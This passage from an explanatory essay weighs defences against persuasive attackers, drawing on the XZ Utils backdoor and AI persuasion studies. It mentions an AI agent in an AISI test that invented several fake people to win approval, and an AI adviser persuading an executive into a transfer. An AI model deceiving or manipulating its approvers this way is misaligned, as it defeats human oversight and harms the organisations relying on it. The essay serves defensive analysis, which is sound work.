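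Checking through a separate channel works only if the persuader doesn't control that channel, which can be hard to ensure when the persuader is patient. In November 2022, Collin replaced his personal address for bug reports with one that reached both him and Tan. Tan later arranged for Google's automatic testing service to send its reports to him and moved the project's website to a place he controlled, so anyone who used these channels to check on Tan would have been going through him.

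The phone call also confirms only who is asking, so it does little against a persuader who doesn't need to impersonate anyone. If an AI adviser has persuaded the real finance director that the transfer is a good idea, she will confirm it sincerely. So would the head of an AI company who has come to believe what his own system tells him.

Delay helps against a sincere but temporary change of mind. Most of the persuasive effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments faded within months, but most decisions can't wait that long, and shorter delays may help less. Delay also gives other people time to notice problems. The first version of XZ Utils with the backdoor came out on 24 February 2024. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used kinds of Linux, before a developer discovered the backdoor on 28 March. If everyone had installed new software on the day of its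 release, they would have had the backdoor for about five weeks before it was discovered.

But delay does harm when a request is urgent. An organisation that holds back every software update for a month also holds back repairs to security holes that attackers are already using. A persuader who wants to prevent action succeeds for as long as the delay lasts. And if a persuader can keep talking to the target during the delay, a longer wait gives him more chances, as the two months of complaints to Collin suggest. Delay probably works best when the persuader can't contact the target until it is over.

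Limits on throughput reduce how many messages a persuader can send and how much he can put in each. When experimenters held AI to the length and speed of human debaters, its advantage over them disappeared. Allowing fewer attempts also helps, even if the approver gets no better at recognising lies. If she fails 1% of the time, she has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 200 attempts, but an 18% chance in 20.

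These limits also restrict honest advisers. A doctor who may read only 300 words about a complicated case could miss the detail that matters. A persuader can also easily evade a limit on each sender by using several senders. The agent in AISI's test invented several people, and Tan seems to have had several helpers, real or fake. The limit therefore has to apply to the decision, so that the approver considers, say, 20 requests of a certain kind each year, whoever sends them. Somebody then has to choose the 20, and the persuader will try to influence that choice.

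A second decider is most useful if she has different information. The backdoor in XZ Utils was discovered this way. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), Freund explains that he found it after noticing odd behaviour on his own machines, including remote logins that used too much processing power. He had not recognised Tan's deception or found a flaw in Tan's arguments. Tan's efforts to win Collin's trust had no effect on how long a login took, so Tan mostly could not influence the evidence Freund relied on.

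In AISI's case, a member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment designed for dangerous programs. They too observed what the code did instead of judging its author. Demir's second opinion from Claude was right, but it was not fully independent, because Claude and the model behind the agent both came from Anthropic and could share some blind spots.

When deciders are given different information, each of them knows less. Someone who sees only a payment's amount and destination can't be fooled by the covering letter, but she also can't tell whether an unusual payment is justified. Dai made the same objection to Christiano's plan for dividing up questions. An organisation can reduce the problem by letting each person see a large part of the case, but then the persuader can reach more of them with the same argument. It could also use debate, so that the approver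 hears from an opponent as well as the persuader, but if both argue from the same documents, a forged document may mislead everyone.

When none of these defences is reliable enough, an organisation can try to limit the damage from a single mistake. BIFOLD (2026), a Berlin research institute that took part in the study of 7,700 people, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and to limit what those accounts can access. For instance, a payment system might cap each transfer so that a deceived approver loses thousands of dollars rather than millions. The company then has to split large legitimate payments, and the cap doesn't help with decisions that can't be divided, such as whether to release a dangerous AI system.

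The XZ case shows how this can work without anyone suspecting an attack. The backdoor reached the login program through other software that loaded the XZ code. In late February 2024, a developer proposed that this software stop loading it, as part of a general effort to reduce unnecessary dependencies. The change would apparently have defeated the attack. One security researcher has speculated that the attacker knew the change was coming and hurried to finish first, which may have made the backdoor easier to discover.

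A persuader can also try to talk someone out of following a procedure. He may say that the director is unreachable, the deal closes in an hour and the phone call can wait until tomorrow. An approver who may make exceptions relies on her own judgement again, and the persuader will argue for an exception instead of for the request itself. A rule that nobody can waive alone prevents this, but it will sometimes stop an honest person in a real emergency. A hospital might accept that risk for changes to employees' bank details, but not for a doctor who needs a patient's records at night.
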